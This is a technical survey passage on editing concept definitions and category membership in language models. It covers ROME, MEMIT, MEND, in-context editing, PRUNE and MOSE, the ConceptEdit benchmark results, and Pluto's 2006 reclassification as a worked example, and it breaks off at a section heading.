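# Editing concept definitions and category membership in language models

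## What a concept edit is and how it is made

Concept editing changes a language model's definition of a concept, or which concept it assigns a particular thing to, without retraining the model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its information about planets, publishers or dogs comes from its training text. Some of that text goes out of date, and retraining is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore built editors, which make one targeted change to a model's answers by adjusting some of its weights (the numbers set during training) or by adding something to its prompt.

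Most editors started with single facts, such as who runs a company. A concept has more parts: a name, a definition, instances (the particular things that belong to it) and usually a superclass, the broader class that contains it. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) represents a concept as a pair $C = (c, d)$, where $c$ is the name and $d$ the definition. In its running example, $c$ is "publisher", $d$ describes a company that prints and distributes printed goods or electronic media, and Victoria University Press is an instance. Anyone who accepts the definition and knows the relevant facts about Victoria University Press can work out whether it is a publisher. A change to one part of a concept should therefore change other parts, and much of the research on concept editing is about whether it does.

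### The planets in 2006

On 24 August 2006, the General Assembly of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted to redefine "planet". Under the new definition (IAU, 2006), a planet of the Solar System is a celestial body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". A body that meets the first two conditions but not the third, and is not a satellite, is a "dwarf planet", which the IAU treats as a separate class rather than a kind of planet. Pluto does not meet the third condition, so it became a dwarf planet, and the number of recognised planets fell from nine to eight.

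Eight days before it adopted the definition that excluded Pluto, the IAU (2006) proposed a draft under which the Solar System would have had twelve planets, including Pluto. The difference came entirely from the wording, since no planets were discovered or lost in between.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, use Pluto's reclassification as their example of an update that cascades, through textbooks, curricula and related explanations. They sort the questions one can put to an edited model into positive probes, where the answer should change, and preservation probes, where it should not. For "planet" the sorting looks like this:

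| Question | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Must a planet have cleared its neighbourhood? | no | yes |
| Is Pluto a planet? | yes | no |
| How many planets orbit the Sun? | nine | eight |
| Is Earth a planet? | yes | yes |
| Is a planet a celestial body (the superclass)? | yes | yes |
| Does Pluto orbit the Sun? | yes | yes |

The last row is easy to forget. In a 2006 note to teachers, the American Astronomical Society's Division for Planetary Sciences made the same point, that Pluto had a new label but still orbited the Sun and would still be visited by the New Horizons spacecraft in 2015. An edit that made a model lose all its knowledge of Pluto would also be a failure.

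The example is hypothetical because it needs a model whose training text stops before the vote in August 2006. Every language model in this literature was trained after the vote, on text that contains the new definition many times. Researchers who build tests avoid this problem by using false changes, which a model cannot have learned from its training text.

### Two kinds of edit

The vote changed both a definition and a category's membership, the two kinds of concept edit that researchers make in language models. Resolution 5A redefined "planet", and Resolution 6A, which passed by 237 votes to 157 with 17 abstentions, classified Pluto as a dwarf planet.

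A definition edit changes $(c, d)$ to $(c, d^*)$, keeping the concept's name and replacing its definition. In practice, the editor receives an input, such as "The definition of planet is", and the text that should follow it. The edit includes no instances of the concept. A membership edit is a pair $(s, c^*)$ of a subject and its new category, such as (Pluto, dwarf planet). *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) gives the example of a pitbull that becomes a cat. The edit includes the subject and the category but none of the properties that cats share.

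After a definition edit, the model therefore has to infer which cases fit the new definition, while after a membership edit it has to infer the properties of the reclassified case. The astronomers stated Pluto's new status explicitly in Resolution 6A, which says that Pluto is a dwarf planet "by the above definition". A definition edit on a language model corresponds only to Resolution 5A, which gave the definition.

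(The phrase "concept editing" also has a second use, for controlling a model's behaviour along some concept by fine-tuning or by acting on its neurons and internal activations; Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, compare methods for that different task.)

### How the editors work

The edited models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each input token and pass these states through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's state. A feed-forward network then processes each state separately. It uses one weight matrix and a simple nonlinear function to turn the state into an intermediate vector, and a second matrix $W$ to turn that vector into an output, which is added to the state. Several editing methods modify $W$.

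**Fine-tuning** is ordinary training on one example. The editor measures how improbable the model makes the new answer ($-\log P$ of the new definition, given "The definition of planet is"), computes which direction to move each weight to lower this number, moves the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. Wang and colleagues confine it to a single feed-forward layer and stop early, to limit how far the weights move. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, meaning that the model learns the one sentence but fails on rewordings of it and may change its answers to unrelated questions.

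**ROME** (Rank-One Model Editing) came out of an attempt to find where a model stores a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its clean value, to see how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward parts contributed far more than attention.

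From this they took the view that a middle feed-forward layer acts as a key-value store. The intermediate vector at the end of the subject's name is the key $k$; the output $Wk$ is the value, some bundle of properties of the subject. To edit a fact is then to make one key fetch a new value:

1. Choose the key $k_*$. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random prefixes and average the intermediate vectors.
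2. Choose the value $v_*$. Search for the output vector that, if the layer produced it at that token, would make the new answer most probable. The weights do not move during this search.
3. Write the pair into the matrix, with as little disturbance as possible to what the layer already stores.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

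Here $C$ summarises which keys commonly occur, as estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, as it should. For any other key $k$ the output shifts by

$$(v_* - Wk_*) \cdot \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key itself and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it, which limits the edit's effect on unrelated subjects. If the edited subject is "planet", the new value enters the computation for "Does Pluto belong to the category planet?" because the question contains that word. "What kind of body is Pluto?" does not contain it, so the edit affects that question only to the extent that Pluto's key resembles the key for "planet". Even for the first question, the model may answer incorrectly, because the search in step 2 rewarded $v_*$ for making the model produce the new definition, not for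 a right answer about Pluto.

The search for $v_*$ includes a penalty, meant to prevent what the paper calls essence drift, that keeps the model's predictions after "{subject} is a" close to what they were before the edit. This is sensible for a fact about Pierre Curie's field of work, and it should help protect the superclass in a definition edit. It looks like a handicap in a membership edit, because the text after "Pluto is a" is what should change. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and its reversal need two separate edits, and by the same reasoning so would "Pluto is a dwarf planet" and "one of the dwarf planets is Pluto".

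**MEMIT** does the same kind of thing for many facts at once and over several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, layers 3 to 8 all play a part in recalling a fact. For each fact MEMIT first finds a target vector $z$: the hidden state that the subject's last token should have at the end of this range for the model to give the new answer. It then takes the gap between $z$ and the present state $h$ and works upwards from layer 3, assigning to each layer $l$ the share

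$$\frac{z - h}{L - l + 1}$$

with $L = 8$ the last layer of the range. Layer 3 gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on, which comes to about equal portions. After each layer MEMIT recomputes the states, because a change low down alters everything above it.

Within a layer the update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, $R$ holds what each of them still lacks, and $C_0$ stands for the old keys, with a weight that the user sets. ROME forces the new key to fetch the new value exactly. MEMIT instead strikes a balance between new and old associations, so a layer can deliver somewhat less than its share and the edit can stop short of its target. The reward is scale. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME, whose accuracy on unrelated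 facts had meanwhile fallen to 0.9% from the unedited model's 27.0%. MEMIT left that figure at 26.6%.

MEMIT is four years old and still a reference point. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it as the representative of its family of editors. Luo and colleagues prefer AlphaEdit, a later editor that they say outperformed both ROME and MEMIT.

**MEND** does not look for a storage site at all. Mitchell and colleagues start from the fine-tuning gradient, the table of directions in which ordinary training would push the weights, and train small networks to turn it into a better weight change. The obstacle is size. For a matrix of $d \times d$ weights, even the simplest network from gradient to update would need about $2d^3$ parameters, which at $d = 10{,}000$ is two trillion. But the gradient from a single token is the product of two vectors of length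 $d$: the layer's input $u$ and the error signal $\delta$ at its output. MEND's network takes in only these two, puts out altered versions $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$, and the edit becomes

$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\, \tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^T$$

with $\alpha$ a learned step size.

Before use, the editor networks are trained on examples that each contain an edit, a rewording of it and an unrelated input. The loss falls when the edited model answers the rewording correctly and rises when its predictions on the unrelated input drift from the original model's. How far an edit spreads therefore depends on MEND's training set. Training on rewordings teaches it to carry an edit to other rewordings, but would not teach it to apply a new definition of "planet" to Pluto, although pairs linking a definition to its consequences could in principle be added. MEND's successors include *HiEdit* (2026),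 which applies the approach to long series of edits.

**In-context editing** puts the change in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For a definition edit, Wang and colleagues put "Definition of planet:" and the new definition before the question. For a membership edit, Powell and colleagues begin with a sentence such as "Imagine that a pitbull was a kind of cat". *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) lists three types of worked examples that more elaborate versions add. Copy examples restate the new fact, update examples reword the question and then give the new fact, and retain examples state a neighbouring fact that should stay the same, such as that Earth is a planet. According to the same paper, too many unhelpful retain examples can push the model back to what its weights contain.

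Unlike the others, this last editor puts the new definition in the same text as the question about Pluto, so the model can attend to the definition while it computes its answer. However, the edit lasts only as long as the definition stays in the prompt.

### Reliability, generalization and locality

Reliability, generalization and locality are the standard scores for all of these methods. Mitchell and colleagues explain them with a model that names Theresa May as the British prime minister and is edited to answer "Boris Johnson" instead. The editor is reliable if the model gives the new answer to the question used in the edit. It generalizes if the model also answers "Who is the UK PM?" correctly. It is local if the model's response to an unrelated question, such as "What team does Messi play for?", stays the same.

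Wang and colleagues carry the scores over to definitions:

- Reliability is the share of tokens in the new definition that the edited model predicts correctly after "The definition of planet is". A definition is a phrase or a sentence, about 13 tokens on average in their data, so a model can get part of it right.
- Generalization is the same share after twenty rewordings of the prompt, such as "To put it simply, planet refers to".
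- Locality is how often the model's predictions stay the same on the definition of some other concept, drawn at random. For one of their edits the other concept is "bacteria".

Random unrelated questions make locality an easy test to pass. The ROME paper found that this kind of score barely registers damage to a model, because an edit is most likely to spill over onto closely related subjects. Meng and colleagues therefore built a harder test, CounterFact, from false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Its neighbourhood questions concern similar subjects that should keep the old answer. After the Curie edit, for instance, MEND turned Robert Millikan, another physicist, into a medical scientist. These are their results on 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each score being the percentage of cases in which the model gave the answer it should have a higher probability than the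 rival one:

| Editor | Edit's own prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The editors score about the same in the first column, but the other two show the usual trade-off. Plain fine-tuning carries the edit over to rewordings but also changes the neighbours, while the capped version leaves most of the neighbours unchanged but misses half the rewordings. ROME does well on both, though its inventors designed the test.

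None of the three scores measures whether the model still counts Pluto as a planet. Rewordings of "The definition of planet is" are still requests for the definition, and locality and the neighbourhood questions cover answers that should not change. A model could recite the 2006 definition under any wording, keep its answers about bacteria the same, and still list nine planets, and it would get full marks on all three. For that reason, the two benchmarks built for concept edits, Wang and colleagues' ConceptEdit and Powell and colleagues' TAXI, add scores of their own.

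## Replacing a concept's definition

ConceptEdit, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests definition edits by replacing a concept's definition with that of another concept. For example, an editing method must make the model define "publisher" as a very tall building, or "military person" as someone who rides racehorses. Most of a concept's old instances do not fit its new definition, so a model that uses the new definition of "publisher" should stop classifying Victoria University Press as a publisher.

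### The data

DBpedia, a public database built from Wikipedia, sorts its entries into a tree of classes. An earlier dataset, OntoProbe, had taken 783 of these classes and fetched up to 20 random instances for each. Wang and colleagues dropped the classes without instances, which left 452 concepts with 8,767 instances (about 19 each) under 22 superclasses. DBpedia lacked definitions, so they took them from Wikidata, another public database, checked them by hand and replaced the unclear ones. The benchmark covers only concrete concepts, not abstract ones such as rules and emotions.

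Each concept has two replacement definitions, both picked at random. The intra replacement comes from a concept in the same superclass, and the inter replacement comes from a concept in a different one. Wang and colleagues expected the intra edits to be easier. However, concepts in the same superclass can be very different, because only the topmost node of the tree counts as the superclass. The branch that holds "military person" runs up through person, animal and eukaryote to species, so a jockey shares its superclass, and a conifer would too. Where a superclass had fewer than five concepts, Wang and colleagues picked from the whole set, so a few of the edits labeled intra probably use a definition from a different superclass.

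### One edit from start to finish

In the record for "military person", the definition is "those who serve as part of an organized armed military force". The intra replacement is the definition of "jockey", someone who rides in horse races or steeplechases. The inter replacement is the definition of "settlement", a place where people live.

For the intra edit, the editor receives the prompt "The definition of military person is" and the definition of jockey as the text that should follow it.

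The record also lists 20 instances, including the American general Earle Wheeler. Before and after the edit, the model is asked "Whether Earle Wheeler belongs to category military person?" The prompt first gives two solved examples, one with the answer yes (FrancoAngeli, an Italian publishing house, belongs to "publisher") and one with the answer no (And Other Stories, also a publishing house, does not belong to "people"). The model should answer yes before the edit and no afterwards, because Wheeler was a general and not a jockey.

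Two of the 20 instances in the record, the 27th Indiana Infantry Regiment and the Central African Republic Civil War, are not people. Most such errors are probably removed by a filter meant to exclude instances missing from the model's knowledge, which puts the same yes-or-no question to the unedited model. If none of a concept's instances pass, the model has to generate one, and this fallback causes problems with one of the four models.

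In the last test, the model writes a definition of "military person", and GPT-4 judges whether it is closer to the definition of a soldier or of a jockey. Wang and colleagues then restore the original weights before editing the next concept, so that no edit affects another.

### The two concept scores

Instance Change is the score for the yes-or-no question. For an instance $t$, a concept $C$ and its redefined version $C^*$, the formula is

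$$\mathbb{I}\big(I_{\theta}(t \in C) - I_{\theta_e}(t \in C^*)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_e$ for the edited ones. $I(t \in C)$ is 1 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. A switch from yes to no gives $1 - 0 = 1$, an unchanged answer gives 0, and a switch from no to yes gives $-1$. The outer symbol usually denotes a function that takes only the values 0 and 1, but some of the published scores are negative, so they must be averages of the plain difference, in percent. At 100, the model would have dropped every instance.

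The scores seem to be based on far fewer than 8,767 instances. All 32 are whole multiples of 1/452, allowing for rounding. ROME's 32.74 on LLaMA-2, for example, is 148/452. One would expect this if Wang and colleagues asked about one instance per concept. A score of 33 based on 452 answers has a margin of error of about four points either way.

Concept Consistency is the score for the definition that the model writes. GPT-4 receives the generated text $g$, the new definition $d^*$ and the old definition $d$, and returns

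$$H(g, d^*, d) \in \{1, 0, -1\}$$

with 1 for a text close in meaning to the new definition, −1 for one close to the old definition and 0 for one that resembles neither. As a check on the grader, a graduate student marked 50 texts by the same rules, ten from unedited models and ten from each of the four editors. The student and GPT-4 disagreed on three. In each of these GPT-4 saw the old definition where the student saw neither. On the 25 texts that GPT-4 put close to the new definition they agreed every time, which is reassuring, though 25 agreements cannot rule out an error rate of up to about one in ten.

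A three-point scale cannot capture all the variation in the generated texts. Some repeat the target definition word for word. In one edit, the old definition described a law firm and the target described an organisation that produces and transmits radio and television programmes. The model wrote of "the process of creating a detailed plan" for such a programme, which is closer to the target than to the old definition but describes a process rather than an organisation. In another edit, the old definition described a prison camp and the target described a minor planet, but the model described a 1945 film directed by Michael Curtiz.

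### Results by model and editor

Wang and colleagues ran four editors on GPT2-XL, GPT-J, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B. They used the default settings of EasyEdit, a software package for knowledge editing, and did not tune the editors for definitions. The first four score columns below are for the intra edits, and the last is Instance Change for the inter edits.

| Model | Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance Change | Instance Change (inter) |
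|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Fine-tuning | 69.18 | 38.51 | 78.96 | 17.70 | 17.48 |
| | ROME | 86.47 | 49.68 | 84.86 | 23.01 | 20.13 |
| | MEMIT | 51.07 | 35.48 | 95.50 | 3.32 | 3.98 |
| | In-context | 88.26 | 86.30 | 70.54 | 4.42 | 3.54 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 92.76 | 57.86 | 19.25 | 22.34 |
| | ROME | 99.20 | 83.01 | 70.14 | 14.16 | 13.27 |
| | MEMIT | 99.83 | 59.84 | 94.20 | 13.05 | 15.27 |
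| | In-context | 88.41 | 86.42 | 69.10 | −18.14 | −17.70 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 89.60 | 84.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| | ROME | 92.46 | 70.92 | 92.75 | 32.74 | 34.51 |
| | MEMIT | 91.18 | 78.47 | 89.89 | 30.75 | 35.62 |
| | In-context | 89.20 | 87.38 | 76.92 | 3.76 | 2.21 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 76.16 | 95.83 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | ROME | 96.47 | 76.11 | 93.99 | 10.62 | 11.06 |
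| | MEMIT | 95.24 | 78.42 | 91.97 | 16.81 | 15.93 |
| | In-context | 90.22 | 88.65 | 81.31 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Fine-tuning LLaMA-2 gives perfect reliability and an Instance Change of 0.66, which is 3 instances out of 452. Fine-tuning Mistral also gives perfect reliability, but no net change for either kind of replacement. ROME is less reliable on LLaMA-2, at 92.46, but the model drops about a third of the instances. Even with the highest Instance Change score, 35.62 for MEMIT on LLaMA-2 with inter replacements, nearly two thirds of the old members remain in the concept. The 32 Instance Change scores average about 11.

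Wang and colleagues say in their discussion that ROME has the clearest effect on instances. It scores highest only for both kinds of replacement on GPT2-XL and for the intra edits on LLaMA-2. MEMIT or fine-tuning scores higher in the other five of the eight comparisons. The model also matters about as much as the editor, since ROME's intra score is 32.74 on LLaMA-2 and 10.62 on Mistral, which is similar in size.

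With fine-tuning, Instance Change falls as locality rises, from GPT-J (locality 57.86, Instance Change 19.25) through GPT2-XL and LLaMA-2 to Mistral (95.83 and 0.0), and the inter edits follow the same order. A plausible explanation is that when fine-tuning changes a model's answers about instances, it does so by disturbing the model generally. An edit that alters 42% of the predictions on unrelated definitions, as on GPT-J, would probably flip some yes-or-no answers too, whatever the new definition was. ROME and MEMIT do not show this pattern, as their best Instance Change scores, on LLaMA-2, come with a locality of about 90.

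In-context editing carries the new definition over to rewordings better than most of the other editors, with generalization above 86 on every model. But it hardly affects membership, even though the new definition is in the same prompt as the question about the instance. Its membership scores on GPT-J are negative. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fallback in their filter. GPT-J often had to supply its own instance and then sometimes answered no when asked whether it was a member. With the new definition in the prompt, it switched to yes, which counts as −1. They call this "somewhat peculiar" and say that it was uncommon in the other models. A score of −18.14 means that switches to yes outnumbered switches to no by 82, so at least 82 of GPT-J's 452 instances started as non-members. An instance that starts at no can never score 1, so no editor could have scored above about 82 out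 of 100 on GPT-J.

Concept Consistency separates the editors quite differently. Wang and colleagues computed it only for LLaMA-2, because the other models produced more repetitive and incoherent text. The counts are out of 452 concepts:

| Editor | Intra: new definition | Intra: neither | Intra: old definition | Inter: new definition | Inter: neither | Inter: old definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
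| None | 8 | 29 | 415 | 1 | 27 | 424 |
| Fine-tuning | 366 | 15 | 71 | 341 | 11 | 100 |
| ROME | 202 | 66 | 184 | 169 | 81 | 202 |
| MEMIT | 264 | 66 | 122 | 257 | 69 | 126 |
| In-context | 302 | 11 | 139 | 269 | 13 | 170 |

Fine-tuning is the best editor at changing definitions but the worst at changing category membership. After an intra edit, the model writes something close to the new definition for 81% of the concepts, but the edit moves only 3 instances. ROME produces the new definition for only 45% of the concepts, the lowest rate of any editor, but it moves a net 148 instances and has the highest intra score for membership.

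This makes ROME's 148 hard to interpret. If the model drops instances because it applies the new definition, those instances should mostly belong to the 202 concepts whose new definition it can state. If they are spread evenly over all 452 concepts, the edit has probably weakened the link between each concept's name and its members without replacing it. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the two groups overlap.

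### Perfect reliability and a wrong definition

After a ROME edit, LLaMA-2 predicts 92% of the new definition's tokens correctly, but it writes the new definition less than half the time. The figures differ because the 92% is a reliability score. Reliability measures how often the model's most probable next token is correct when the model is given the correct beginning of the definition at every step.

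In one example from Wang and colleagues, the target definition is about the period of time when the sun is visible. When the edited model is given the definition up to any point, it ranks the correct next word first, such as "of" after "the period", so its reliability is 1.0. But when the model writes the definition itself, it describes the period during which organised baseball games take place.

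A model that ranks every correct token first, given the correct tokens before it, would reproduce the target word for word if it always wrote its most probable token. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's failure to do so to sampling, which sometimes picks a less probable token. After "the period", the model wrote "during" instead of "of". The scoring did not cover what the model would write after "the period during", and what it wrote next seems to be the old meaning.

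A little arithmetic shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 at each of 13 steps, the average length of a definition in the set. Each correct token is then the most probable one, so reliability is 100%. The chance of sampling the whole definition without a slip is

$$0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$$

or about one in eighteen. At 0.95 per token it is still only about one in two. Not every slip matters, since some lead to a synonym, and others can be disastrous.

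Reliability can also be too harsh. For the target "a sports person that plays curling", the model wrote "sportsperson that plays curling", which is correct, but its reliability was only 0.86. Reliability can be too lenient as well. Another edit scored 0.67 even though the target was a person who has travelled to space and the model wrote "group of vascular plants".

This matters less for facts, because the new answer is often a name of a few tokens. In zsRE, a common set of fact edits that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, most answers are shorter than ten tokens.

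### Near and distant replacements

For single edits, reliability differs little between replacement definitions taken from the same superclass (intra) and those taken from a different one (inter). The difference is under five points on GPT2-XL and under one point on the three larger models. There is a modest gap in the generated definitions, where all four editors succeed more often with intra replacements, by 25 concepts for fine-tuning, 33 each for ROME and in-context editing, and 7 for MEMIT. Wang and colleagues suggest that the existing link between two concepts in the same superclass makes the swap easier. Part of the gap existed before editing, since the unedited model already wrote something close to the new definition for 8 intra concepts and 1 inter concept.

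Inter edits do not consistently score higher than intra edits on Instance Change. Across the 16 pairs of model and editor, the inter score is higher in seven, lower in eight and the same in one. The largest rise from intra to inter is MEMIT's on LLaMA-2, from 30.75 to 35.62, and most of the differences are under two points. If edited models sorted instances by the new definition, inter edits should score clearly higher. An intra swap can leave a few members in place, since some military people have also ridden in steeplechases, but an inter swap should remove everyone, since no person is a settlement. Whether a model drops an instance does not seem to depend much on the content of the new definition.

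Wang and colleagues also compared concepts by their place in the tree. A leaf concept, such as "publisher", has no classes below it, while a mid-level concept, such as "company", has several. Some editors produced the new definition slightly more often for leaf concepts, but the gap was small, and they saw no reason to treat the two differently. Their comparison covers only the wording of the definition. ConceptEdit does not test whether a model still classes publishers and banks as companies after an edit to "company". A later benchmark, RelEdit, tests the consequences of a new definition more widely.

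### Distorted or barely touched

Wang and colleagues describe the effect on instances in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write in the abstract that existing editors can "distort the related instantial knowledge" and so perform poorly, but in the conclusion that the editors have "a very limited impact on the underlying instances".

Both descriptions have some support, since ROME and MEMIT change the category membership of about a third of the instances on LLaMA-2 and fine-tuning changes almost none. But "distort" is an odd word for what Instance Change measures. Under a new definition of "publisher", Victoria University Press should leave the category, and the benchmark counts this as a success. Distortion would be damage to something that should have stayed the same, such as the model's knowledge of which country the press is in. ConceptEdit does not test for such damage, since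 its locality questions cover only the definitions of other concepts.

The conclusion is therefore closer to the numbers. Wang and colleagues add a possible explanation from a tracing experiment, which suggests that a model links instances to concepts in a different place from the one where it keeps the definition. (The yes-or-no question also has weaknesses of its own as a test of membership.)

### Many edits in a row

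Wang and colleagues reset the model after every edit. Anyone who wanted to keep a model up to date would leave each edit in place and add the next one on top. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, studied what then happens to the weights. After $N$ edits the matrix $W$ has become

$$W_N = W + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Delta W_j$$

A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number, $\kappa = \sigma_{max}/\sigma_{min}$. Ma and colleagues prove that as $\kappa$ grows, so does the upper limit on how far one more edit can push a stored key away from its value. When they made a series of fact edits to LLaMA-2, $\kappa$ rose quickly because the largest singular value kept growing while the smallest stayed about the same. Between 10 and 200 edits, the largest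 singular value of the summed updates grew from 7.25 to 57.61 with ROME and from 7.46 to 935 with MEMIT.

Their remedy, PRUNE, leaves $W$ alone and shrinks the updates. Any singular value $\hat{\sigma}$ of the summed updates that exceeds the largest singular value $\sigma_{max}$ of $W$ becomes

$$\log_\alpha \hat{\sigma} - \log_\alpha \sigma_{max} + \sigma_{max}$$

where the user chooses $\alpha$. If $\sigma_{max}$ were 10, for instance, the value of 57.61 would come down to about 11.8 with the natural logarithm. PRUNE relies on the idea that the very large singular values mostly reflect overfitting, so that shrinking them costs little of what the edits were for.

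Most of their experiments concern facts, but one uses ROME to apply edits from ConceptEdit to LLaMA-2 (7B). They made all the edits one after another, then tested the final model on every edit. The last column gives its score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

| Edits | Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance Change | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ROME | 49.15 | 52.58 | 35.68 | 25 | 75.13 |
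| 50 | ROME | 55.42 | 49.45 | 19.94 | 12 | 20.67 |
| 100 | ROME | 28.25 | 30.18 | 5.68 | 10 | 12.29 |
| 200 | ROME | 10.14 | 8.65 | 5.31 | −8.99 | 0 |
| 20 | ROME with PRUNE | 75.66 | 58.35 | 71.7 | 25 | 89.38 |
| 50 | ROME with PRUNE | 56.51 | 45.55 | 73.16 | 8 | 85.15 |
| 100 | ROME with PRUNE | 46.22 | 42.26 | 64.06 | 20 | 90.78 |
| 200 | ROME with PRUNE | 35.82 | 34.95 | 46.65 | 32 | 72.9 |

Wang and colleagues reported a reliability of 92 and a locality of 93 for ROME after a single edit to a LLaMA-2 model of the same size. After 20 edits in a row, these fall to 49 and 36. After 200, the model solves none of the maths problems, and its Instance Change is negative. The negative score probably means little, because the model is hardly answering questions by then.

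PRUNE keeps the model working, but between 50 and 200 edits the model gets worse at predicting its new definitions (reliability falls from 57 to 36) while dropping more of the old instances (Instance Change rises from 8 to 32). This pattern fits accumulating damage to the links between names and members better than it fits a model that drops instances because it has learned the new definitions. The early scores are also very noisy. If Ma and colleagues tested one instance per concept, the Instance Change score of 25 after 20 edits represents only five instances.

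Ma and colleagues conclude that concept edits score lower than the same number of fact edits, that they degrade both the edits and the model's general abilities faster, and that ROME mainly changes the definition while the old instances remain members. Their results support all three as descriptions, but give weaker support to their further conclusion that concepts are harder to edit because they are more abstract than facts. The new definitions are several times as long as the typical answer in a fact edit, so each edit has to teach the model more tokens, and this alone might explain the lower scores and faster degradation. Comparing concept edits with fact edits of equal length would settle whether it does.

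### The newest editors

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, took up the same problem with a different kind of update. Where ROME and its successors add a matrix to $W$, their editor, MOSE, multiplies $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$, one that rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. The product $RW$ has the same singular values as $W$, so the condition number stays the same however many edits follow. To find $R$, MOSE solves

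$$\min_{R^TR = I}\ \lambda \lVert RWK_0 - WK_0 \rVert_F^2 + \lVert RWK_E - V_E \rVert_F^2$$

Here $K_0$ holds the keys to preserve, $K_E$ the keys of the new edits and $V_E$ the values that the new keys should fetch. The first term penalises changes to old associations, the second penalises misses on new ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. MOSE computes the exact solution from a single matrix decomposition. It chooses which layer to edit according to how strongly each layer responds to the input, and also edits the two neighbouring layers.

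Xu and colleagues compared MOSE with six other editors on ConceptEdit. The table gives the results, in percent, on LLaMA-3-8B after 4,000 consecutive edits. RECT keeps each update sparse, EMMET extends ROME's exact update to batches of edits, and AlphaEdit confines its updates to directions that barely affect existing knowledge.

| Editor | Intra: reliability | Intra: generalization | Intra: locality | Inter: reliability | Inter: generalization | Inter: locality |
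|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RECT | 40.1 | 27.6 | 21.8 | 35.3 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| EMMET | 42.3 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 38.8 | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| PRUNE | 67.7 | 47.6 | 35.0 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 31.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 81.5 | 71.9 | 63.4 | 70.1 | 60.1 | 52.1 |
| MOSE | 97.0 | 83.8 | 71.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.6 |

The reliability gap between intra and inter edits, which was small for single edits, is now wide, at 18 points for MOSE. It is about as wide on the other two models that Xu and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. The gap also bears on the claim that concepts are harder to edit than facts. On LLaMA-3-8B, MOSE has a reliability of 98.9 on CounterFact, the set of false statements from the ROME paper, and its intra edits are only two points behind. Most of its shortfall on concepts comes from inter edits, which use the definition of a distant concept.

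ConceptEdit has only 452 concepts, so the run of 4,000 edits must have repeated concepts, about nine times each on average, or used material beyond the published set. Repetition would make the definitions easier for a model to retain. It might also help explain why PRUNE's reliability is 68 here after 4,000 edits but was 36 after 200 in the earlier study, though the models also differ.

Few other recent editing methods have results on these data. *EtCon* (2025), for example, covers four other benchmarks, and *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends concept-level editing to models that also take images, using different data.

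Xu and colleagues report reliability, generalization and locality for MOSE and the methods they compare it with. They do not report Instance Change, although they describe ConceptEdit as a way to examine how changes spread through a model. After 4,000 edits, LLaMA-3-8B correctly predicts 97% of the tokens in its new intra definitions, but no published figure shows how many of the old instances it still classifies as members.

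## Testing what should follow from a new definition

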